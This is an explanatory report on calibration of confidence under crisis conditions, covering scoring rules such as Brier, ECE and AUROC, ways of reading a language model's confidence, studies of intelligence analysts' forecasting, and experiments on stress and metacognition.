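# Calibration of confidence under crisis conditions in people and language models

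## What is calibrated confidence, and what makes a case a crisis?

Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. A doctor who makes a hundred diagnoses at 90% confidence is well calibrated if about ninety are correct. If only seventy are, she is overconfident. The same standard applies to a weather forecaster, an intelligence analyst or a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Meteorologists developed some of the first ways to measure calibration, psychologists used it to study human judgment, and computer scientists now apply it to models.

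A crisis makes calibration matter more and probably makes it harder to achieve. An officer with ten minutes to decide whether a missile warning is real has little chance to check it, and believing a false warning or dismissing a real one may have terrible consequences. People also take medical and legal questions to language models, often with no way to check the reply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the danger in such cases lies less in the errors themselves than in the lack of any warning about them.

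The formal definition, as Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give it, is

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ from 0 to 1.}$$

Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. One false claim made with 90% confidence doesn't prove that a person is poorly calibrated, since about one in ten such claims should be false.

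### Three advisers and a hundred alarms

Suppose a control room receives 100 alarms in a year, and 60 of them are real. For each alarm, three advisers state the probability that it is real. Adviser A knows only the yearly rate, so says 60% every time. Adviser B says 90% for 50 of the alarms, of which 45 are real, and 30% for the other 50, of which 15 are real. Adviser C divides the alarms into the same two groups but says 100% for the first and 0% for the second.

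A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but B is the better one to have on duty because only B can tell real alarms from false ones. This ability is called discrimination, and it measures how well confidence separates true claims from false ones, whatever the average level of confidence. Forecasters call it resolution, and psychologists call it metacognitive sensitivity. C discriminates as well as B, but 5 of the alarms that C called certain were false, and 15 of those that C ruled out were real.

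A score that takes in both qualities comes from Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, who wanted a fair way to grade rain forecasts. Write $p_t$ for the stated probability and $y_t$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The Brier score is the average squared difference:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}(p_t - y_t)^2$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. (Brier's original version added the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2, double the modern yes-or-no form.) A is off by 0.4 on the 60% of alarms that are real and by 0.6 on the 40% that are false, which gives a score of 0.6 × 0.16 + 0.4 × 0.36 = 0.24. B scores 0.15. C is exactly right on 80 alarms and off by 1 on the other 20, which gives a score of 0.20.

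In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split this score into three parts, reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, writes them as follows:

$$B = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - P_k\right)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\left(\frac{o_k}{n_k} - \bar{o}\right)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{o}(1-\bar{o})}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

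Here $P_k$ is one of the probabilities the forecaster uses, $n_k$ is how often the forecaster uses it, $o_k$ is the fraction of those cases that turn out real, and $\bar{o}$ is the overall rate. Despite its name, reliability is a penalty, and it is zero for a calibrated forecaster. Uncertainty depends only on the alarms, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three advisers.

| Adviser | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
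|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| B | 0 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

In Siegert's derivation, reliability is the improvement a forecaster would get from replacing each stated probability with the rate at which the event followed it. Changing C's 100% forecasts to 90% and C's 0% forecasts to 30% would make them the same as B's. Relabelling wouldn't help A, who lacks the information. Miscalibration is therefore easier to repair than missing information, as long as somebody has kept a record of similar cases.

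The squaring in the Brier score matters too. If an adviser believes an alarm is real with probability $q$ but reports $p$, the expected penalty is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q),$$

which is smallest when $p = q$. An adviser who is 90% sure and says 100% raises the expected penalty from 0.09 to 0.10. If the control room graded on the plain distance between forecast and outcome, the same exaggeration would cut the expected penalty from 0.18 to 0.10, and honest advisers would lose out. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a scoring rule proper if no other report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper. Brier himself had forecasters like C in mind: anyone who hopes to beat the system with unjustified zeros and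 ones, he wrote, "is fooling nobody but himself".

Overconfidence has a simpler formula. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, take it over from psychology:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}$$

Confidence here means confidence in the answer the adviser favours, so C's 0% counts as total confidence that the alarm is false. C is 100% confident every time but right only 80 times in 100, which makes it overconfident by 20 percentage points. B is 90% confident when it favours "real" and 70% confident when it favours "false". Its confidence averages 80%, and it is also right 80 times in 100. Because C's confidence never varies, nobody can use it to tell which 20 verdicts are wrong.

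Research on language models leans heavily on the expected calibration error, or ECE. Guo and colleagues used it to show that the neural networks of 2017, though more accurate than those of a decade earlier, were worse calibrated. The analyst sorts claims into $M$ bins by confidence, measures the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share correct, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of claims in its bin:

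$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

C has an ECE of 0.20, while A and B both have an ECE of zero. ECE's failure to distinguish A from B is a serious weakness. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions with ten answers each and found that a rule that always output 50% had an ECE of 0.00, though it carried no information about any answer. ECE also depends on the choice of bins, and because it is an average, a large gap in a bin with few cases may have little effect on it. For high-risk uses, Guo and colleagues therefore define a maximum calibration error, which is the gap in the worst bin.

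The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the chance that a randomly drawn true claim carries higher confidence than a randomly drawn false one, with ties counting half. A coin toss gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the claim "this alarm is real", A gets 0.5 and B and C both get about 0.81. A high AUROC does not show that confidence is calibrated. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the extreme example of someone who reports 100% when right and 99% when wrong. This person discriminates perfectly, but their confidence is useless as a guide to how likely an error is. Servajean and Servajean also warn that AUROC tends to rise with skill at the task, so a difference between two models may only mean that one is better at it.

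Computing any of these measures requires, for each case, only a confidence level and a judgment of whether the claim was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the public technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration figures.

### Being too sure, and being too sure of oneself

In everyday speech, people use "overconfident" for at least three faults. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, separate them with the example of a ten-question quiz. A student who thinks he got five right when he got three has overestimated his performance. A student who thinks she got the best score in the class, when half the class beat her, has ranked herself too high, which they call overplacement. The third fault, overprecision, is excessive certainty that a belief is accurate, as when someone gives a range they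 are 90% sure contains the length of the Nile and the range is far too narrow.

These faults don't always travel together. In Moore and Healy's own experiment, 82 participants took 18 quizzes each. On the hard ones they overestimated their scores and yet tended to place themselves below other people, and on the easy ones both errors reversed. (The first half of that pattern, overconfidence that grows with difficulty, is the hard-easy effect.)

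Most studies ask for confidence one question at a time, which makes it impossible to separate two kinds of overconfidence. Someone who is 95% sure that absinthe is a liqueur, but is right on such questions only 75% of the time, is too sure both of the belief and of having scored the point. Average confidence minus accuracy mixes the two, and so does ECE. This hardly matters in a control room, since either fault produces the same wrong confidence estimate about the alarm. Overplacement is a separate concern because it affects which of two disagreeing advisers insists on being heard.

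### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model produces text one piece at a time. The pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. Given all the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token it could produce next. The software picks one, often by a weighted random draw, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ made up of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, the probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

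$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Strictly, these numbers are the probabilities that a word comes next, though they look like confidence. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same mistake, that mistake may well be the most likely next word.

Developers begin by training the model only to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer anything. Given a question, it may write a second one, as if the text were an exam paper. Post-training then turns the base model into a usable assistant. The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes the usual stages. Developers first train the model on examples of instructions paired with good replies, then on human judgments about which of two replies is better and on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece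 of code. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in ability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone.

Post-training matters for calibration because it changes the next-token probabilities, from which a researcher might hope to read the model's confidence. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, explains that even the stage that trains on examples changes these probabilities, because it updates all of the model's parameters.

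There are three main ways to read a model's confidence. The most direct is token probability. For example, a researcher can ask the model whether an alarm is real and measure how much probability it puts on "yes". This works well for one-word answers but less well for long ones, because the product of the token probabilities shrinks with every added word and the same meaning can be phrased in many ways. A common workaround is to show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is true or false, and compare the probabilities of those two words.

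Stated confidence is the probability or phrase, such as "fairly sure", that a model gives when the prompt asks how confident it is. It is available for almost any question, and ordinary users can see it. But it is generated text like the rest of the reply, so it may not match the model's underlying token probabilities.

The remaining method is to ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. If 12 of 16 replies mean the same thing, confidence in that answer is 75%. Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, note that this resembles a theory of human confidence in which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree. The method depends on variation between replies reflecting uncertainty about the world, as Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation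 in Large Language Models*. If a model has thoroughly absorbed a falsehood, it will repeat it in all 16 replies, and the method will assign that falsehood 100% confidence.

The three readings can differ wildly for one and the same model. Matta and colleagues put 1,500 short factual questions to a mid-sized Qwen model and measured calibration error with a relative of ECE. The error was 0.25 for agreement among replies, 0.70 for the true-or-false token probability and 0.78 for stated confidence. That is one model on one hard set of questions, and the ranking needn't hold elsewhere. Steyvers and Peters report that token probabilities usually discriminate better than stated confidence, while Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite work in which stated confidence was the better calibrated of the two. A claim that a model "is overconfident" therefore means little until one knows which reading it rests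 on. (Researchers also train separate programs to predict a model's errors from its answers or its internal activity, but these need a stock of past answers already marked right or wrong.)

### Four features of a crisis

The word "crisis" covers anything from a cardiac arrest to a nuclear alert. Four features of such cases make it hard to keep confidence calibrated: high stakes, time pressure or stress, unfamiliarity, and rarity. Each can occur without the others, and there's no reason to expect them all to harm calibration in the same way.

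The control room example shows why stakes matter. If responding to a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and ignoring a real one does 9, responding makes sense whenever the probability that an alarm is real is above 10%. With A or B on duty, the room responds to all 100 alarms, and the 40 false ones do 40 units of harm. With C on duty, it ignores the 50 alarms marked 0%. Ignoring the 15 real ones among them does 135 units of harm, and responding to the 5 false alarms among the other 50 adds 5 more. C has a better Brier score than A but does three and a half times as much harm. An average score can't show this because it doesn't account for how much harm each error does.

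High stakes can also distort the probability an adviser states. In principle, they should change what the adviser recommends but not the probability. But an adviser who dreads missing a real alarm may say 60% while believing 30%. Steyvers and Peters point out that such apparent miscalibration can be the best policy, given the consequences of each kind of error. However, the stated probability then already takes those consequences into account, and a commander who doesn't know this may adjust for them a second time.

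Time pressure limits how much evidence an adviser can check. The adviser is presumably right less often as a result, but this alone doesn't harm calibration. Someone whose accuracy falls from 80% to 60% is as well calibrated as before if their confidence falls by the same amount. The question is whether confidence does fall under time pressure. Stress also releases hormones such as adrenaline and cortisol, which act on attention and memory and might change how certain people feel as well as how well they judge.

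Unfamiliar cases cause trouble because a forecaster's calibration depends on the set of cases it is measured on. Matta and colleagues prove that a perfectly calibrated source can be badly miscalibrated on part of the set. Their proof is easy because it picks out the very cases the model got wrong, but a source can also be miscalibrated on a group that someone could pick out in advance. For example, 10 of the 50 alarms B marked at 90% might have come from a new type of sensor, with only 5 of those 10 real, while all 40 from the old sensors were real. B is still perfectly calibrated across the 50 alarms, because 45 were real. But if the control room then replaces all its old sensors with the new type, an alarm B marks at 90% will have only a 50% chance of being real. Machine learning researchers call such a change in the cases distribution shift. Moore and Healy's theory similarly implies that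 people should judge their own performance better in domains they know.

A rare event can still be familiar. Pilots rehearse engine failures that most of them will never meet. But rarity makes calibration harder, partly because rare events supply few outcomes to learn from. Also, confidence that was accurate when real alarms were common is too high when they are rare. B puts 45 of the 60 real alarms in the high pile, or 75%, and 5 of the 40 false ones, or 12.5%. Suppose B sorts alarms equally well, but only 1 in 100 is real. Out of 10,000 alarms, the high pile now holds 75 real ones and about 1,240 false ones. If B still says 90% for that pile, B will be right about 6% of the time.

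A language model has no stress hormones, and the nearest thing it has to a deadline is an operator's limit on its computation. Unfamiliarity and rarity can still affect it much as they affect B, since its training text contains little about rare events and nothing about some new ones. Stakes and pressure can affect it through the prompt. In the formula above, every token probability is conditional on $x$, so a sentence such as "you have thirty seconds and thousands of lives depend on this" can change those probabilities even when it adds no evidence about the alarm. The model has also learned from much human writing about emergencies, in which people sound frightened, decisive or both.

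How much a prompt's wording affects a model's measured confidence seems to depend on how confidence is measured. Xia and colleagues tested ten ways of estimating confidence, none of them based on agreement among replies, and found that most were stable when the prompt changed in form but not in meaning. Matta and colleagues measured agreement and found that a paraphrase shifted it by 16 percentage points on average. Describing a danger changes a prompt's meaning as well as its wording, and models do react to it. When Servajean and Servajean told three models that one of two possible answers carried a high risk, all three shifted their choices in line with the warning. But they measured the models' answers, and a model can become more cautious in its choices without its confidence becoming better calibrated.

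## How well calibrated are people who make high-stakes judgments?

National security is one of the few fields in which researchers have scored thousands of probability judgments by professionals whose mistakes can lead to deaths. Officers and officials who answered quick surveys were badly overconfident, but Canadian analysts writing real intelligence reports were somewhat underconfident. These are the kinds of people who advise governments in a crisis, though neither group made its judgments during one. The surveys were part of a college course, and the analysts were mostly forecasting months ahead.

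### One famous error

On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies issued an estimate on the Soviet military build-up in Cuba. Sherman Kent's Board of National Estimates, the CIA group responsible for such estimates, judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles there that could reach the United States. Its main reason was that, as far as it knew, the Soviet Union had never placed such weapons outside its own territory, even in Eastern Europe. On 14 October an American spy plane photographed the missile sites, and the two countries came close to nuclear war.

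The board's error suggests that it was overconfident but does not prove it. The board gave no number, but suppose it was 90% sure that there would be no missiles. A calibrated board gets one in ten such claims wrong, and this may have been one of them. An overconfident board whose 90% claims come true only 60% of the time gets four in ten wrong, so it is four times as likely to be wrong on any one claim. Someone who initially thought the two kinds of board equally likely should therefore put the chance of overconfidence at 80% after one error.

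Even 80% is too high, because the Cuba estimate was not picked at random but is famous for being wrong. If a board makes 20 claims at 90% confidence, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, if the board is calibrated, and close to 100% if it is overconfident. Learning only that there was an error somewhere in the 20 claims therefore raises the probability that the board is overconfident from 50% to 53%.

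A single success doesn't show good calibration either. John McCone, the director of the CIA, suspected missiles and was right, but only a long record could show whether he or Kent was well calibrated. *Beacon and Warning* (2018), a study of Kent and his office, describes the office's predictive record as "decidedly mixed".

### Nearly 1,900 officials in class

For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023 from 1,894 officials studying at the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and the Norwegian Defence Intelligence School. About three-quarters were serving military personnel, and the rest were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and similar bodies. In most classes over 90% of students took part, so the results aren't limited to people who like answering such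 questions.

Each official read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each was true. Most statements concerned present facts, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. The officials were told not to look anything up.

Statements that officials gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 57% of the time (the article's introduction gives 58%). Statements they gave a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. When they expressed certainty by answering 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their profession does not seem to have made them less overconfident, since 775 members of the public who took one of the same surveys online were about as overconfident.

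The officials' average Brier score was 0.280. Anyone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.250, and 68% of the officials did worse than that. They weren't ignorant: the statements they thought likelier were in fact true more often. But excess confidence cost them more than their knowledge gained them. With 57% of the 90% statements true, the average penalty on those statements was

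$$0.57 \times 0.1^2 + 0.43 \times 0.9^2 = 0.354,$$

and answering 57% instead would have cut it to 0.245. By Friedman's calculation, 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had been less certain of every answer.

They also leaned towards believing whatever statement they were reading. Friedman tested this by giving some officials a question and others its mirror image. For example, half might estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and the other half the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two averages should add up to 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 of them. If the same thing happens in a control room, a commander who asks how likely an alarm is to be real may hear a higher number than the answer to "How likely is it to be false?" would imply.

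The choice of questions probably doesn't fully explain the officials' overconfidence. A survey writer can make almost anyone look overconfident by choosing questions with surprising answers, but the officials were if anything more overconfident on 2,546 forecasts, whose answers nobody knew at the time. Unfamiliarity with percentages doesn't explain the errors either. Some officials answered in words from a list that American intelligence agencies use, and 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

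Low effort is a more serious limitation. The officials had little at stake and no chance to investigate, so Friedman treats the results as a measure of intuition. He argues that intuition matters because it influences later analysis, and because officials under stress and short of time may have little else to go on. But the survey was not conducted during a crisis, and nobody told the officials that lives depended on their answers, so it remains unknown whether such stakes would have made them more or less confident.

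### Two minutes of training, and three hours

Friedman also tested a remedy for overconfidence. Before starting the survey, 689 randomly chosen officials read a short explanation that earlier classes had been overconfident and that almost everyone would have scored better by being less certain, with a graph of the results. They spent an average of two minutes on it. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the 643 officials who had not seen the explanation. About nine-tenths of the gain came from being less certain.

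This is a good result for two minutes' work, though a score of 0.274 is still worse than the officials would have got by answering 50% every time. We don't know how long the benefit lasts, because each official took only one survey, straight after reading the explanation. Friedman acknowledges that some brief interventions may only prime people without giving them a lasting skill. The officials had also come to a college to learn, so they may have been unusually willing to take the advice.

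Advice to be less confident helps only people who are overconfident. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, gave 70 Canadian analysts a commercial course lasting three to four hours. Before and after the course, the analysts answered questions about the populations of large cities. Some questions asked for a range that they were 90% sure contained the true figure. Their ranges were far too narrow at first, and the course brought them much closer to calibration. Other questions asked whether one city was larger than another. The analysts were underconfident on these questions before the course, and the course made them more underconfident.

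Analysts who improved a lot on one task were no more likely to improve on the other. The course apparently lowered everyone's confidence without making them better at recognizing when they were right. The course would have looked like a clear success if Kelly and Mandel had tested only the ranges.

### Forecasts in real intelligence reports

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) scored 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian government unit whose 15 analysts covered the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts attached a number to each forecast in internal versions of their reports. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch a war within six months. Two experts from outside the unit later judged the outcomes.

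The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases, and their discrimination, measured by AUROC, was 0.94. The Brier score was 0.074 (reliability 0.016 − resolution 0.182 + uncertainty 0.240). The slight miscalibration came mainly from caution, with confidence averaging 7.6 percentage points below accuracy.

Mandel and Barnes left out forecasts that were too vague to score, which might have made the analysts look more accurate than they were. When they assigned rough values to these forecasts, the Brier score stayed below 0.10. They also derived a correction that raises 75% to 90% and 90% to certainty. It cut the typical gap between forecast and outcome from about 13 points to about 5, but they tested it on the same forecasts they had derived it from, and they advise other agencies not to copy it. Turning every 90% into certainty would also be dangerous in a case like Cuba. In their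 follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2018), they scored 2,013 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words, and again found good calibration with some underconfidence.

American reports have a less consistent record. Kent's board regularly estimated which countries would seek nuclear weapons, and Miller (2022) tabulates how those judgments turned out in the online appendix to *Learning to Predict Proliferation*. In 1957 and 1958 the board predicted 14 developments with certainty, and 6 came true. Between 1960 and 1966 it predicted 31 with certainty, and 29 came true, as did 25 of the 33 it put at 75%. Of the 35 developments it ruled out in that period, 3 happened. The board was therefore fairly well calibrated on nuclear proliferation at about the time it made its most famous mistake, on the related subject of Cuba.

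Miller believes that the board learned from its early failures, and has evidence against several rival explanations. The share of correct judgments rose from 56% in 1958 to 92% in 1960, but the board had no noticeable turnover between those years. New spy satellites mostly photographed countries other than those on which the board improved. The board's judgments didn't become vaguer either, since the share too vague to score was slightly lower in the 1960s. This makes learning plausible, though it doesn't show what the board learned or how.

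Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, examined 41 American reports from 2012 to 2014, each the consensus of analysts from several agencies. From these they drew 99 questions about whether an event would happen. The reports expressed likelihood in words, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability they implied for each event. The average was roughly 43%, but only 18 of the 99 events happened. Of the 24 events given a probability of around 70%, 8 happened, and of the 29 given around 30%, 1 did.

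Forecasts near both 70% and 30% overrated the chance that something would happen, much as Friedman's officials overrated the chance that a statement was true. This made the forecasts near 70% overconfident and those near 30% underconfident. But some of the error may have come from the readers. In 22 of the 83 cases where at least two readers answered the same question, their figures differed by 50 percentage points or more, and Stastny and Lehner found that readers' own opinions had some influence on their figures.

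### Forecasters who expect a score

The Good Judgment Project won a forecasting tournament that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran to improve geopolitical forecasting. *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition* (Moore, Swift and colleagues, 2017) analysed 494,552 of the project's forecasts, which 2,860 volunteers made over three years. The volunteers were well educated, and most spent several hours a week on the task, but the project hadn't selected them for expertise. A typical question was whether the United Nations General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by a certain date. IARPA left out questions it considered too easy, those with a probability below 10% or above 90%.

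On average, the volunteers were 65.4% confident and were right 63.3% of the time, so they were overconfident by only 2.1 points. Their calibration was worst at the top of the scale. Forecasts at 95% came true 90% of the time, while forecasts at 100% came true only 84% of the time. Extreme forecasts were especially unreliable when volunteers made them soon after a question opened. Crisis advisers are often in that position, because people want an answer from them while they still have little information.

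The project randomly assigned some volunteers to an hour of online training and some to teams, which exchanged information and arguments online. People who worked alone were overconfident by 4.3 points without training and 2.0 points with it. People in teams were overconfident by 2.8 points without training and 0.7 points with it. The benefit of training lasted through a forecasting year of about nine months, far longer than Friedman could measure. However, these volunteers also saw their Brier scores regularly, which may have helped them retain what they learned.

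Moore and colleagues liken their volunteers to weather forecasters, the classic example of a well-calibrated profession. A 1981 review for the US Office of Naval Research, reproduced in part by Daily Speculations (2023), describes weather forecasters as "quite well calibrated". In a 1977 study by Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, forecasts of rain for the next day had an average Brier score of 0.13, while Moore's volunteers scored 0.14 in the last week before a question closed. The comparison is loose because a Brier score reflects more than calibration, but both groups put numbers on their forecasts and find out how they did. A rain forecaster finds out the next day, whereas an officer who watches for missile attacks may go through a whole career without seeing a real one.

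### Why the results differ

No single experiment has compared all these groups, and they differ in many ways. Looking at them together still rules out some simple explanations.

| Judgments | Review by others | Regular scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officials' surveys, 2015–23 | No | No | Badly overconfident |
| Canadian reports, 2005–11 | Yes | No | Somewhat underconfident |
| US nuclear estimates, 1957–58 | Yes | No | Badly overconfident |
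| US nuclear estimates, 1960–66 | Yes | No | Fairly well calibrated |
| US reports, 2012–14 | Yes | No | Overrated the chance of events |
| Good Judgment volunteers | In teams only | Yes | Slightly overconfident |

Question difficulty probably explains part of the gap. The officials found their questions hard, while the Canadian analysts, judging by their results, had much easier ones. The hard-easy effect alone would then tend to make the officials overconfident and the analysts underconfident. In the same survey, Kelly and Mandel's analysts were underconfident on the comparisons between cities, where they got 80% right before the course, and overconfident on the ranges.

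But hard questions don't always produce overconfidence. The tournament questions were hard by design, and the volunteers were wrong more than a third of the time, but their confidence was low enough to match. The Canadian forecasts showed the reverse of the usual effect, with analysts underconfident by a median of 10.6 points on forecasts that experts rated harder and 4.4 points on easier ones. The follow-up study also didn't support the idea that the analysts did well mainly because their topics were easy. Stastny and Lehner suspect that hard questions explain the poor calibration of the reports they studied, but they are relying only on their impression of how hard the questions were.

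Another explanation is that the officials were guessing quickly, while the analysts had time, evidence and colleagues. In the Canadian unit, a manager reviewed each forecast and other experts usually commented on the draft. Friedman suggests that such an organisation may restrain its members' natural overconfidence and even overcorrect it. But review can't be sufficient, because Kent's board supervised the failed estimates of 1957 and 1958 as well as the later ones, and several agencies had agreed on the American reports of 2012 to 2014. Review doesn't seem to be necessary either, because volunteers who worked alone and without training were overconfident by only 4.3 points. Unlike the officials, they had time to look things up and change their minds.

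Fast feedback may help explain why the weather forecasters are well calibrated. Its absence may also help explain the overconfidence of the political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They were not scored promptly, and Moore and colleagues report that they were overconfident by 12 points on average. Physicians can stay confident on difficult cases even when they are wrong, and the feedback they get is often ambiguous. Mandel and Barnes point out that a doctor whose patient recovers has little reason to question the original forecast.

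But the volunteers were well calibrated from the start, and their calibration didn't improve with years of experience, so learning from their scores can't be the main reason. Perhaps knowing they would be scored was enough. The Canadian analysts avoided overconfidence without any systematic scoring, and Kent's board improved by 1960, when most of its 1957 forecasts were still unresolved because its forecasts normally covered ten years.

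Mandel and Barnes favour accountability as the explanation for their analysts' underconfidence. The analysts had to defend each forecast to managers and to sceptical readers in government, and a mistake on an important question would harm them most. Underconfidence was greater on forecasts that experts rated as more important for policy, with a median of 7.1 points against 4.4 for less important ones. This held after adjusting for difficulty, but importance and difficulty together explained only about an eighth of the variation. Kelly and Mandel expected analysts to be overconfident in a survey where nobody would hold them to account, but found this in only one of two tasks.

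Accountability may also push a forecast in either direction. Analysts may overstate the probability of a war if they fear blame for missing it, or understate it if they fear blame for a false alarm. The American reports of 2012 to 2014 made events look too likely, which would be consistent with a fear of missing them, but Stastny and Lehner did not test this explanation.

A crisis makes people more accountable for what they say and leaves less time for anyone to check it. If the Canadian analysts were cautious because they were accountable, an emergency might make them even more cautious. But they might instead rely on the kind of intuition that misled Friedman's officials, if their caution came from having time and review. None of these studies varied time pressure or stress, so they can't show which explanation is right.

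## What do stress and time pressure do to human confidence?

When researchers put volunteers under stress or a deadline, average confidence mostly stayed level or fell. This gives little support to the common belief that stress makes people overconfident, as when an officer seizes on the first explanation of a missile warning and stops doubting it. A few small experiments suggest that people under stress may be as sure as ever on average but worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. None of these experiments took place in a real emergency, and most used tasks with nothing at stake, such as finding a faint pattern on a screen.

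### A stressful speech, and a test a year later

In *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out*, Reyes, Silva and colleagues (2015) put 120 Chilean students through a standard laboratory stress test. Each student gave a ten-minute talk on video and did mental arithmetic in front of three unfriendly judges. The researchers measured cortisol, a stress hormone, in the students' saliva, then picked nine students with high levels after the test, nine with medium levels and nine with low ones.

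A year later, these 27 students came back for a visual task. A screen flashed two sets of six striped patches, each for a fifth of a second, and one patch in one set had slightly more contrast. The students said which set contained it and marked their confidence on a line from "guess" to "absolutely certain", which the researchers read as 50% to 100%. Each student did this 320 times. The researchers had adjusted the contrast beforehand to make the task about equally hard for everyone.

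The students were right 83% of the time and 84% confident on average, and neither figure differed significantly between the groups. Students with a strong cortisol response were therefore no more overconfident than the rest, but their confidence was worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones. The AUROC for a person's own answers was 0.68 in the high-response group, 0.73 in the middle group and 0.78 in the low group. An AUROC of 0.68 means that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one about 68 times in 100.

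A made-up example shows why such a drop could matter. Suppose an adviser gives 100 verdicts and is 96% sure of 54 of them and 61% sure of the other 46. If 52 of the sure verdicts and 28 of the doubtful ones are right, the adviser is well calibrated and has a discrimination of 0.78. Now suppose that under stress the adviser sounds just as sure and makes just as many errors, but three of the errors move from the doubtful verdicts to the sure ones. Discrimination falls to 0.68. Average confidence still matches accuracy, at 80%, because the adviser is now overconfident when sure and underconfident when in doubt, and the two cancel out. A commander who double-checks only the doubtful verdicts would miss five errors instead of two.

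The experiment doesn't show that stress caused the difference between the groups. The cortisol readings were a year old, and nobody had to give a speech before the visual task. The only deliberate stress came halfway through, when the experimenter walked in and said there was a problem with the student's responses. Perhaps students with a strong cortisol response differ from others in some lasting way that also makes them worse judges of their own answers.

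Reyes and colleagues think this unlikely. The groups had similar scores on a questionnaire about lasting anxiety. The high group's heart rates also varied more during the first half of the task, which the researchers take as a sign that just being in the laboratory stressed these students. But that difference disappeared when they included the second half, and all three groups reported about the same anxiety. With only nine students in each group, the size of the effect is also uncertain.

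### Cortisol in a capsule

In *Hydrocortisone decreases metacognitive efficiency independent of perceived stress*, Reyes, Vivanco-Carlevari and colleagues (2020) tested cortisol directly. They gave 22 men 20 mg of hydrocortisone, which is synthetic cortisol, and 24 men a placebo. Earlier research suggests that this dose raises cortisol about as much as real acute stress does, for example in military training. The men then did much the same visual task.

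AUROC tends to rise with skill at a task, so the researchers used a measure that adjusts for skill. It comes from signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks. The quantity $d'$ measures how well someone tells the two possibilities apart. In a memory test, for instance, it is

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate}),$$

where $z$ converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. A second quantity, meta-$d'$, is the level of skill that would produce the person's pattern of confidence ratings if those ratings drew on all the evidence behind each choice. The measure is the ratio of the two:

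$$\text{metacognitive efficiency} = \frac{\text{meta-}d'}{d'}$$

A ratio of 1 means that confidence reflects all the evidence behind the choice, and a lower ratio means that it reflects only part of that evidence.

The hydrocortisone group had lower efficiency in the first three of five blocks of trials, but not in the last two. Average confidence did not differ between the groups. The men who took the hormone also didn't report feeling more stressed, so they had no obvious reason to trust their own confidence less.

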